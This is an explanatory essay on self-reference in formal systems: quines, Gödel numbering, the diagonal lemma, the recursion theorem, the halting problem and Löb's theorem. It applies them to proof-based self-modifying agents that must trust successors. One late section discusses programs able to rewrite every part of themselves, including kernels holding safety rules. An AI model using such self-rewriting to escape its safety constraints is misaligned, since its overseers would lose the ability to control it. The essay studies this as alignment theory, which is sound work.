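# Self-reference and quining in formal systems for self-modifying agents

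## Formal theories, and agents that act only on what they can prove

A self-modifying agent is a program that pursues a goal and can rewrite its own code. Before a rewrite, it has to judge whether the new version will still serve the goal. The new version will usually reason in much the same way as the old one, so the agent has to reason about a reasoner like itself. Logicians have studied a similar situation since 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that a theory of the whole numbers can express statements about its own proofs, and that such a theory, if it is free of contradictions, cannot prove that it is. His proof uses self-reference, which programmers know from the quine, a program that prints its own text. "Quine" also refers to any construction that gives a program or a sentence its own description.

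From about 2013, a small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, applied this logic to self-modifying agents. They studied a deliberately simple agent, which acts only when it has a proof that the action is good, and asked when it could approve a new version of itself.

### Theories, proofs and numbers

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a program can check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, .... "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. In PA, x′ means the number after x, so 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0″. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 uses both: 0′ + 0′ equals (0′ + 0)′ by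 the second axiom, and 0′ + 0 equals 0′ by the first, so the sum is 0″. A program can check each step by comparing strings of symbols. When logicians write that a theory T "proves" a statement φ, they mean only that a proof of φ in T exists.

PA also contains induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each formula of the language, so there are infinitely many, but a program can still recognise them all (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). Without induction, the remaining axioms prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and each further case, but not the general statement that 0 + x = x for all x.

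PA is about numbers, and Gödel connected it to proofs, which are texts, by numbering the texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* sketches a version that starts by giving each symbol a number. Suppose "0" gets 1, "=" gets 2 and the negation sign "¬" gets 3. One common way to turn a string into a single number is to use the symbol numbers as exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and its negation becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 4200. Factorising the number gives the formula back. Negation becomes an arithmetical function that takes 90 to 4200, and the other operations on formulas become arithmetical functions too. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it also gets a number.

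Checking a proof is mechanical, and PA can express any mechanical check as a relation between numbers. PA therefore has a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof of the formula numbered y. Adding "there is an x such that" in front gives the provability predicate, written □. The formula □φ means that a proof of φ exists, and □ₜφ means that one exists in the theory T. For instance, □(1 + 1 = 2) is a true statement of arithmetic, because some number encodes the proof above.

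If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because T can prove that a particular number encodes a proof of φ. But if T does not prove φ, it may be unable to prove ¬□φ, because that is a claim about all of the infinitely many candidate proofs.

### Consistency, soundness and models

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, since PA proves 0 ≠ 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent that relied on an inconsistent theory could find a proof in favour of any action.

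Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the things it describes. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" gives a theory that is also consistent, by Gödel's theorem mentioned above, but unsound, because the new axiom is false. The axiom claims that something exists, in this case a proof, that no search will ever find. An agent that trusted such a theory might accept a proof that a job will eventually get done when it never will.

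A theory can include a false statement of arithmetic without contradiction if it has a model, meaning a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. To get a different model, we can add to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies those few, so the extended theory is consistent. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, and in a model of this one c is larger than every ordinary number, which makes the model nonstandard. The false statement "PA proves 0 = 1" can hold in a nonstandard model because one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "number of a proof of 0 = 1", though that element corresponds to no finite text. PA cannot exclude such models, which is one way to see why □φ can be true in a model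 of PA while φ is false.

The soundness schema for T is the set of statements "if φ is provable in T, then φ" (□ₜφ → φ), one for each formula φ. Anyone who relies on T's proofs accepts these statements at least tacitly.

### Self-modification as building a successor

Most formal models of an ideal agent place it outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees the screen, presses the buttons and never has to think about his own brain as part of the game. They contrast him with an agent who lives inside her environment and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. She can change her own parts to improve herself, but she can also damage herself or spoil her goals.

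For an agent of this second kind, editing its own code and building a separate machine are the same sort of action. Either way, the agent is responsible for how the resulting program behaves. That program is its successor, whether it runs in a new machine or in the old one. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build this into their definition of an action, which fixes both what the agent does to the outside world and the internal state in which it leaves itself. Rewriting the code therefore gets no special treatment, and leaving it alone amounts to choosing an identical successor. They take the general approach from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, whose agents treat their own future versions as part of the environment. By contrast, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's well-known model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future self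 will go on choosing well.

The successor view also helps resolve a disagreement over what counts as self-modification. The disagreement arose in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky announced his paper on the subject with Marcello Herreshoff. One commenter observed that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another proposed avoiding the problem with an AI whose thinking and decision procedures stay fixed while only its beliefs change. A third thought the dividing line was whether an agent can foresee how its own beliefs will change and judge whether it will decide better as a result. The successor view supports the third position, because even an agent with fixed code passes control to its later self, and if it plans ahead, it needs some reason to expect that self to make good decisions.

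Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve further ones. They called this pattern "tiling" because it repeats like the tiles on a floor.

### The suggester and the verifier

An agent that acts only on proofs needs a source of ideas and a standard for accepting them. Fallenstein and Soares separate the two. The suggester is an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts. After an observation o it either reports failure or proposes an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of the sentence

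EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

EU stands for expected utility, the probability-weighted average payoff, and f(o) is the action that a fixed fallback policy would take, such as doing nothing. The verifier checks the proof line by line. The agent performs a if the proof is valid, and f(o) if the proof is faulty or the suggester has failed.

The agent never has to calculate EU; it only needs a definition of EU precise enough to use in proofs. This definition contains the agent's entire model of the environment, including probabilities.

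If T is sound, such an agent never does worse than the fallback by its own measure of expected utility, even if the suggester is buggy or adversarial. This is because it takes either the fallback action or one that T proves to be at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a system "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is there to find beneficial actions, and the verifier and fallback are there to prevent destructive ones. But the guarantee depends on how EU is defined, and if the definition misdescribes the world, a valid proof can still support a disastrous action.

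A toy world makes all this easier to follow. Suppose a computer has two memory registers, and the goal is that they hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. The numbers 2 and 6 do it. The payoffs are:

| What happens to the registers | Payoff |
|---|---|
| They hold numbers with sum 8 and product 12 | 20 |
| The agent leaves them untouched | 0 |
| Anything else | −1000 |

The fallback is to leave the registers alone. A suggester might find the answer by trial and error or by solving x² − 8x + 12 = 0, but the verifier requires only a proof that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, which takes a few lines in PA. If the suggester proposes 3 and 5, the sum is right but the product is 15, so it can't supply a valid proof and the registers stay as they are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's (2013) general criterion is that an action must provably lead either to the goal or to a harmless default. For the registers,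 with these payoffs, this is equivalent to a provable payoff of at least 0.

The large penalty gives the agent a reason to be strict, but the payoffs do not require it to act only on proof. A gambler who was right with probability p would expect 20p − 1000(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 50/51, or about 98 per cent. An agent that was 99 per cent sure of its numbers would therefore gain on average by writing them down. The proof-based agent would refuse because the model stipulates that it acts only on what it can prove.

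### Why proofs, when real agents are uncertain

Nobody in this literature expects a working AI to run on formal proofs alone. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces another paper by Fallenstein and Soares, acknowledges this but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares wanted a model of abstract reasoning because an agent that could predict every move of a smarter successor would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to trust decisions it cannot foresee, which they call the Vingean principle. In their view, the usual mathematics of expected utility does not satisfy this principle, whereas a proof can cover all of a program's possible actions without listing them.

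Fallenstein and Soares admit that logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world, but argue that it is a natural one for describing source code, which is what a successor is. Yudkowsky adds that testing a new version on sample problems leaves some chance of a fatal error, and that the total risk grows if each rewrite brings an independent chance. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of getting through a thousand rewrites without a fatal error is only about 37%. Proofs do not add a new risk with each rewrite. The only risks are that the axioms are false or that the chip does not execute the code as written.

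Yudkowsky's broader defence is an analogy with chess. A recipe for perfect play on an infinitely fast computer is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not give even that recipe would be confused about the game and would have no hope of building a player with limited time. He grants that the comparison may not carry over to self-modifying AI. The analogy is also weak because the perfect player and Deep Blue play by the same rules, while reasoning by proof and reasoning by probability follow different ones. Logic is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never cancel an old theorem, whereas new evidence often lowers a probability. Yudkowsky says that the split between suggester and verifier breaks down for this reason in agents that maximise expected utility.

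A commenter on his post took the doubt much further, arguing that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions. With so many candidate models, the commenter said, work on any one of them has only a tiny chance of mattering. Yudkowsky replied that a first formalisation is useful because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do, much as AIXI had done for general intelligence. That is a fair defence of a starting point, but it does little to change the commenter's estimate that the work is unlikely to matter.

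Better support comes from evidence that the difficulties remain when the formalism changes. Fallenstein and Soares point to a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities and still has one of the two main problems of proof-based agents, in almost the same form. However, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat proof-based agents as the historical setting of the subject and obtain basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They follow an observation by Stuart Armstrong that the logical obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The proof-based agent is therefore best read as an exact model of one difficulty, and it cannot show how much of that difficulty affects real systems.

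### What the first agent has to prove

Now suppose that, in the register example, the first agent considers building a successor to write the numbers instead of writing them itself. The successor has the same design with a better suggester, and its verifier accepts proofs in a theory T′. The first agent does not know which numbers the successor will choose. It could easily work them out with 2 and 6, but the toy case stands in for tasks where it could not, so we do not allow it to look ahead.

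By reading the successor's code, the first agent can prove in its own theory T that the verifier lets nothing through without a valid proof. Write Good(b) for the statement that writing the pair b leaves the registers with sum 8 and product 12. Then T proves, for all pairs b at once:

if the successor writes b, then Good(b) is provable in T′.

If the successor writes nothing, the registers stay untouched and no harm is done. But the first agent's criterion concerns the registers themselves, and what it needs is a proof of a different statement:

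if the successor writes b, then Good(b).

The step from the first to the second is an instance of the soundness schema for T′. A human engineer who believes in T′ would take this step without proof, just as the earlier argument for trusting the verifier assumed that T was sound. The agent cannot, because it may use only what T proves. For which theories T′ can T prove that whatever T′ proves about the registers is true, and can T′ ever be T itself?

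## How a program or a sentence can contain a description of itself

An agent deciding whether to trust a successor that shares its design needs a description of that design, and so of itself. A program can contain such a description by quining, which stores a description with a gap in it and computes the missing part. A finite program cannot quote its complete text instead, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole program, leaving no room for the quotation marks or any other code.

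### A program that prints itself

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, give a two-line Python program that is essentially this one:

```python
t = 't = %s\nprint(t %% repr(t))'
print(t % repr(t))
```

The first line is data. It stores a string called t, a template for the whole program in which %s marks the gap where the template itself belongs. Inside the string, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.

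The second line contains the instructions. The function repr(t) returns the string as a programmer would type it, including the quotation marks. The operator % puts that quoted string into the gap in the template and turns %% into %. The output therefore consists of "t = ", the quoted template, a line break, and the text of the second line, which together are exactly the program. The regress stops because the gap in the quoted copy is left unfilled.

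In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter named programs that print their own source code "quines", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, but the idea is older. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compare his answer to a quine in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Von Neumann's machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of these three parts. The constructor follows the blueprint to build a new machine, the copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and the controller then attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine both follows it as instructions and copies it as data.

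A program can print its own text in easier ways. A Python program can open its source file, and *A JavaScript Quine, and the recursion theorem* analyzes a very short quine that works because JavaScript keeps the source text of every function. These programs rely on something outside themselves to supply the right text, whereas the template version needs only string operations.

A program can also do more with its text than print it. If we replace print(...) with print(len(...)) in both lines, the program prints 62, the number of characters in its own source.

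### A sentence about its own number

In arithmetic, substitution plays the role that printing plays in a program. Suppose the formula "v is even", where v is a variable, has code number 1000. Putting 1000 in place of v gives the sentence "1000 is even". In general, let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. Then d(1000) is the code of "1000 is even".

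That sentence is about the formula's code, not its own code, which is d(1000). We can build a sentence about its own code from the formula "d(v) is even", whose code we call e. Replacing v with e gives the sentence G, "d(e) is even". By the definition of d, d(e) is the code of G, so G is true exactly if its own code is even.

In the numbering that gave 0 = 0 the code 90, every code is even, because the first symbol always contributes at least one factor of 2. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves G. If we start with "d(v) is odd" instead, we get another self-referential sentence, which PA disproves, and neither sentence is paradoxical.

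The diagonal lemma extends the construction to any property that arithmetic can express. For every formula α(y) with one free variable, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ α(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the code of G. The proof in Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, goes as follows.

1. Computing d is a mechanical operation on texts, so PA has a formula D(x, y) that expresses "y = d(x)". For each particular number n, PA proves that D(n, y) holds exactly when y is d(n).
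2. Let β(v) be the formula "there is a y such that D(v, y) and α(y)". In words, d(v) has the property α. Let e be the code of β(v).
3. Let G be the sentence β(e). By the definition of d, its code is d(e).
4. By step 1, with e for n, PA proves that G is equivalent to α(d(e)), which is α(⌜G⌝).

The two sides are different strings, but PA proves them equivalent. If α(y) is "no proof of the formula with code y exists", the result is a sentence G equivalent to the statement that G has no proof, G ↔ ¬□G. Gödel used such a sentence in 1931.

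Logicians have long found it hard to see why this proof works. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes one who had hoped that such a deep theorem would have an insightful proof and concluded, "No such luck." Serény relates the proof to Kurt Grelling's puzzle about adjectives that do not describe themselves. "Monosyllabic" is one, since it has five syllables, and the puzzle is whether "non-self-descriptive" is another. The function d likewise applies a formula to its own name. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) confirms the lemma with a machine-checked proof for PA and for much weaker theories.

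The construction depends only on the text of a sentence or program, not on its meaning. As Higuchi points out, two formulas can be provably equivalent and still have different codes, so a statement about the code of one may be false of the other. Similarly, a successor with one redundant line of code has a different text from its predecessor, even if the two always behave alike.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

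Programs are texts, so they have numbers too, and with a suitable numbering every number stands for some program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies this to modern AI agents, since a trained model and the code that runs it together form one finite string of bits. Its impossibility proofs about self-improvement use adversarial candidates, which it constructs with a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.

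By Kleene's recursion theorem, if a computable function f turns every program into a program, then some program e behaves exactly like f(e). On each input, e and f(e) either give the same output or both run forever.

To prove it, define for each number x a program q(x), which does the following on an input z:

- run program x on the number x;
- if that halts with some output v, run program v on z.

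Writing out this program only requires inserting x into a fixed text, so q always returns a program, even if the program q(x) never halts. The function that takes x to f(q(x)) is therefore also computable, so some program b computes it. Let e be q(b). Given an input z, program e runs program b on the number b and obtains f(q(b)), which is f(e). It then runs f(e) on z, so e and f(e) behave alike.

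The theorem lets a programmer write code as if it already had its own source. Suppose we want a program that takes an input z and carries out some procedure on z and its own text. Let f(x) be the program that takes z and carries out the procedure on z and the text x. The theorem supplies a program e that behaves like f(e), so e carries out the procedure on z and its own text. For a quine, the procedure ignores z and prints the text. Kavvos (2017), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*, gives the example of a computer virus, which needs its own text to write it into other files.

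The theorem does not lead to a contradiction, even when f(x) is the program that runs x and adds 1 to the result. In this case, the theorem gives a program e that runs itself and adds 1 to the result. If e had an output, that output would be one more than itself, which is impossible for a number, so e runs forever.

### The pattern they share

In all three constructions, something is applied to its own description and a further operation is applied to the result.

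| | Quine | Diagonal lemma | Recursion theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-application | Fill template t with its own quotation | Put the code e into formula e | Run program b on the number b |
| Further operation | Print | The property α | The function f |
| Outcome | The output is the program's text | PA proves G ↔ α(⌜G⌝) | e and f(e) behave alike |

The mathematician William Lawvere described the pattern in general terms in 1969. Higuchi explains it with a table whose rows and columns have the same labels. The entry E(a, x), in row a and column x, is the result of applying description a to x, so the diagonal entries E(x, x) are the cases of self-application. Now apply some operation g to every diagonal entry. If the resulting list is itself a row of the table, say row a, then its entry in column a gives

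E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)).

So g leaves E(a, a) unchanged. If g changes every possible entry, as swapping 0 and 1 does, this calculation proves that no such row can exist.

Higuchi warns that the pattern alone proves neither theorem. Each application needs its own proof that the required row exists. The proof in logic uses the fact that PA can express substitution, and the proof for programs uses an interpreter that can run any program, including those that never halt.

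### Quines in a typed language

Python does not require the programmer to specify the template's type, but Gross and colleagues constructed quines in a language that requires every expression to have one. That language is Agda, a proof assistant whose type checker verifies proofs. The project is closely related to the work on self-modifying agents. Gross records in *lob* that he started on a well-typed quine with Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015.

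Agda treats a type as a proposition and a program of that type as a proof of it. For instance, a function of type A → B turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it proves "if A, then B". The empty type ⊥, which has no members, represents a contradiction. The language must be total, meaning that every program halts, because otherwise a program that ran forever could count as a proof of any proposition.

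Gross and colleagues define a small language inside Agda and represent its programs as syntax trees. For each type X of the small language, □X is the Agda type of syntax trees for programs of type X. The rule for applying functions takes a member of □(A → B) and a member of □A and returns a member of □B. No rule produces a badly typed tree, so a member of □X is always a valid proof of X, and □ means "provable" as before. The small language also has its own version of □, which lets it state propositions about its own proofs. To show that the small language is consistent, Gross and colleagues write an Agda function that turns each tree into an Agda value. This function would turn a tree of type ⊥ into a member of Agda's empty type, so no such tree exists if Agda is consistent.

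In a typed language, the usual quine's template would need an infinitely long type. The template is a tree with a gap, and the gap must accept the tree of something with a gap, whose gap must accept the same kind of tree, and so on. Gödel's codes avoid this problem because they are plain numbers, whatever they encode. The typed solution is to put each tree in a box labeled with the kind of gap the tree has, so that the gap only has to accept boxes. When the program opens a box, it checks the label and uses a dummy tree if the label is wrong.

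In a simpler version, they assume the quine as a primitive of the language. Let F(v) be a type with a gap v for the description of a type. They add a type called Quine F, along with programs that convert in both directions between

Quine F and F(⌜Quine F⌝).

This is the diagonal lemma with a pair of conversion programs in place of the equivalence. If F(v) is □v → X, then Quine F is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X". The paper derives Löb's theorem from this sentence in about a hundred lines of code. The boxed version no longer assumes a ready-made quine, but it still assumes a built-in repr, and the paper leaves removing that assumption to future work.

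Löb's theorem states that a theory that proves □X → X also proves X. For programs, □X → X is the type of an interpreter, which takes the syntax tree of a program of type X, runs it and returns the value. A language that could interpret all its own programs would have such a function for every X, including ⊥. Löb's theorem would turn the function for ⊥ into a program of type ⊥, which is a proof of a contradiction. A consistent total language that satisfies Löb's theorem therefore cannot contain its own interpreter. The types □X → X for all X also correspond to the soundness schema, so the missing interpreter corresponds to the proof that the first agent in the register example was looking for.

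The argument applies only to total languages, in which every program halts. Python can interpret Python without contradiction because Python programs may run forever. Kavvos shows the same effect in a typed language with both an evaluator for every type and a version of the recursion theorem. Together, these yield a program that does nothing but evaluate itself forever.

The condition about Löb's theorem matters too. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built a self-interpreter for Fω, a language in which every program halts. Gross and colleagues discussed the case with Brown and concluded that it is not a counterexample. The Fω representation has no separate syntax for types, so Löb's theorem cannot take the form the argument requires.

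### Programs that rewrite every part of themselves

Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical size could only build machines simpler than themselves. In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI and use the recursion theorem to define a program above it.

The source of such a program consists of a body and a description of the body. The body has three parts:

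- a kernel, which contains a simulator, a copier and a controller;
- a block of parameters, which specifies an evaluator, a modifier, a limit on simulation time and the point where execution starts;
- a payload, which is free storage.

The kernel decodes the description to recover the body, then puts the description back in front to get the full source, much as the Python quine does with its template. In each cycle, the program simulates its own source for a limited number of steps. The evaluator assesses the record of the simulation, and the modifier computes the source of a successor, which runs next. The steps are limited because the recursion theorem requires a function that always returns an answer.

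Zhang and colleagues write g(x) for the source that this process of simulation, evaluation and modification produces from x. They apply the recursion theorem directly to g and obtain a program ω that behaves like g(ω). But g(ω) is the successor of ω, so taken literally, the first rewrite does not change the program's behavior. Their definition requires a program that outputs g(ω), which we can get by applying the theorem to the function that turns x into a program that prints g(x).

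Once the first program exists, it does not need the recursion theorem again. After a change to the payload or the parameters, the modifier writes a new description to match the new body, so the successor can still read its own source. Replacing the kernel takes more care because the kernel carries out the changes. The program first stores the new kernel in its payload as data. It then moves the starting point so that its successor runs the new kernel, which can safely overwrite the old one.

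According to the completeness theorem, ω can reach every possible source text in finitely many rewrites, with every program before the last still working, and some such sequence of rewrites reaches each part of the body. The proof of the first claim goes through all possible payloads until one contains the target text t, then uses a modifier that simply outputs t.

The proof chooses these modifiers freely, but the definition of a rewrite requires each program to use the modifier it has stored. A stored modifier and evaluator determine exactly one successor, so ω has only one possible sequence of rewrites. That sequence ends if it reaches a text that is not a program of the required form. There are infinitely many such texts, and ω can reach at most one of them, so the theorem is false under the paper's own definitions. If we may choose the modifiers, the theorem is true but nearly trivial,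 because a modifier that always outputs t reaches t in one step.

The same gap weakens the paper's main conclusion about safety, that a safety rule written into the source is secure only if something outside the program enforces it. A program whose modifier edits only the payload will keep a rule in its kernel forever. The construction does show that no part of the layout is protected merely by its position.

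In general, the rewrites need not make a program better. Zhang and colleagues give a guarantee only for a special version, which rewrites itself only after finding a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. They argue that this version is equivalent to the Gödel machine, an earlier design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, and so inherits his theorem that every such rewrite is globally optimal, given consistent axioms and a utility function that can be formalised. The threshold remains a conjecture: a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the general architecture of body and description. They do not claim that current language models have this architecture. They survey experiments and find partial and unreliable self-knowledge in these models, which they call "quasi-introspection". They give up exact self-verification and ask only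 that a program trust its successor approximately, over a limited stretch of simulated time.

### Having the text without trusting its conclusions

A program can have its own source code without being able to predict what it will do. Suppose a program obtains its source by quining and simulates it on the current input to find its own output. The simulated program also begins by simulating itself, as does the one inside that, so the simulation never produces an answer. A time limit stops the regress, but then the program only has results for the steps it has simulated.

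Proofs can establish more than a simulation can, but the agent still has to trust them. By quining, the agent in the register example can obtain its full source, which includes the axioms of its theory T and the code of its verifier, but not a proof that the theorems of T are true. To approve a successor with the same verifier, the agent also needs the instances of the soundness schema for T that concern the registers.

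## What the diagonal argument forbids: truth, halting, consistency and Löb's theorem

An agent might want a single statement that everything T proves is true, instead of the infinitely many statements of the soundness schema. The language of arithmetic cannot express one because it has no formula for truth. Alfred Tarski proved this in 1933 by applying the diagonal lemma to a supposed one. Similar arguments show that no program can decide which programs halt and that a consistent theory can prove neither its own consistency nor its own soundness schema.

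### Truth

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held exactly when x was the code of a true sentence. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(y), would give a sentence M with

M ↔ ¬True(⌜M⌝).

If M were true, True(⌜M⌝) would hold, so M would be false. If M were false, True(⌜M⌝) would fail, so M would be true. This is the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", except that M would be a statement about whole numbers, which has to be either true or false, so no such formula exists.

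The argument assumes only that the language can express substitution, and addition and multiplication are enough for that. Likewise, if T is a consistent theory strong enough for the diagonal lemma, there is no formula True such that T proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ, because the equivalence for M would contradict the one above.

A richer language can still define truth for a poorer one, as set theory does for arithmetic. Arithmetic can also define truth for limited classes of its own sentences. For equations between particular numbers, such as 2 × 6 = 12, the definition amounts to calculating both sides and comparing the results.

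Provability in PA, unlike truth, can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, written □. The provable sentences of PA and the true sentences of arithmetic therefore cannot be the same set. If PA is sound, some true sentences have no proof in PA, which is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

### Halting and other behaviour

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program p and input z, whether p halts on z. Suppose H were such a program. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program D that has access to its own text. On input z, D runs H on that text and z. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. H's output is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

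The argument assumes that H always gives a correct answer and that programs have unlimited time and memory. We can easily decide whether p halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps. A checker that may answer "don't know" can also be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The verifier in the register example is such a checker, since it rejects every proposal without a valid proof, including some that would have worked.

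Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A program's behaviour is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Suppose S decided such a property, which program a has and program b lacks. Let D be a program that runs S on D's own text, then behaves like b if S answers yes and like a if S answers no, so that S is wrong about D. One such property is never outputting a pair of numbers whose sum differs from 8, so no program can decide exactly which programs have it. The same limit applies to any automatic check of whether a rewrite improves a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as being shorter than a thousand characters.

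Turing's result also limits what PA can prove about programs. If p halts on z, PA can prove it from a record of the computation. If PA also proved "p never halts on z" exactly when that was true, a program could decide halting by searching PA's proofs until it found a proof that p halts on z or a proof that it never does. So if PA is sound, some programs run forever but PA cannot prove that they do.

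### Consistency

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥, or Con(T) for short, expresses the consistency of T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T).

The original argument uses a sentence G with G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, because it can check the proof, and it would prove ¬□G by the equivalence. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, and hence Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

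The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that carrying out the reasoning inside T takes a little more arithmetic than the first incompleteness theorem does. How the formula □ describes proofs also matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser considered a formula that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, Rosser's formula holds of exactly the same sentences as □, yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. This is because PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and proves, for each smaller code, that it does not belong to a proof of 0 = 1. The result does not carry over to ordinary provability, because PA cannot prove that the two formulas agree.

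A proof of Con(T) in T would be poor evidence that T is consistent, since an inconsistent T would prove it too. Gödel's theorem matters for self-modifying agents because Con(T) is an instance of T's soundness schema: "if ⊥ is provable in T, then ⊥" is equivalent to "⊥ is not provable in T". A consistent T therefore cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema. An agent that has to trust proofs about registers needs other instances, and Gödel's theorem does not directly settle which of those T can prove.

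### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H, is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the question "deceptively simple". H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, so neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction.

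Martin Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that H is provable. An early version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's problem, and a referee suggested the general result now called Löb's theorem:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's sentence is a special case, because □H → H is one half of the equivalence that defines H.

The assumption in Löb's theorem is about what T can prove, not what we believe about T, as Levine points out in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). If T is sound, every statement □φ → φ is true, but by Löb's theorem T can prove only those whose conclusion φ it can already prove.

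For example, PA proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable in PA, then 1 + 1 = 2", because it proves that 1 + 1 = 2. It cannot prove the corresponding statement for the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a result in combinatorics that is true but has no proof in PA. If PA is consistent, it also cannot prove the corresponding statement for the false sentence "3 × 5 = 12".

Löb's proof relied on five conditions on the provability predicate, four of them from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Modern versions use three, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

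- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can check any particular proof. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ needs only one more line to become a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 stated within T: if φ has a proof, then T can prove that it has one. D1 applies only to theorems, so it does not let T prove φ → □φ, which means that if φ is true, it is provable.

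The proof starts with the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | line 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | D2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | assumption of the theorem |
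| 8 | □L → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | line 9 and D1 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for every φ, whether or not T can prove □φ → φ. They show how to turn a proof of L into a proof of φ. Given a proof of L, line 1 gives us a proof of □L → φ. Checking the proof of L gives us a proof of □L. Together, these give a proof of φ.

By line 7, φ holds if it is provable, so φ also holds if L is provable (line 8). By line 1, this is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and with it φ. Together with L, the assumption □φ → φ therefore produces a proof of φ, even though it appears to give φ only once a proof has been found. The argument also works inside T, so T proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

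The theorem still holds after small changes to the provability predicate. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that a weaker condition, such as □φ → □□□φ, can replace D3. The proof then uses a sentence L equivalent to □□L → φ.

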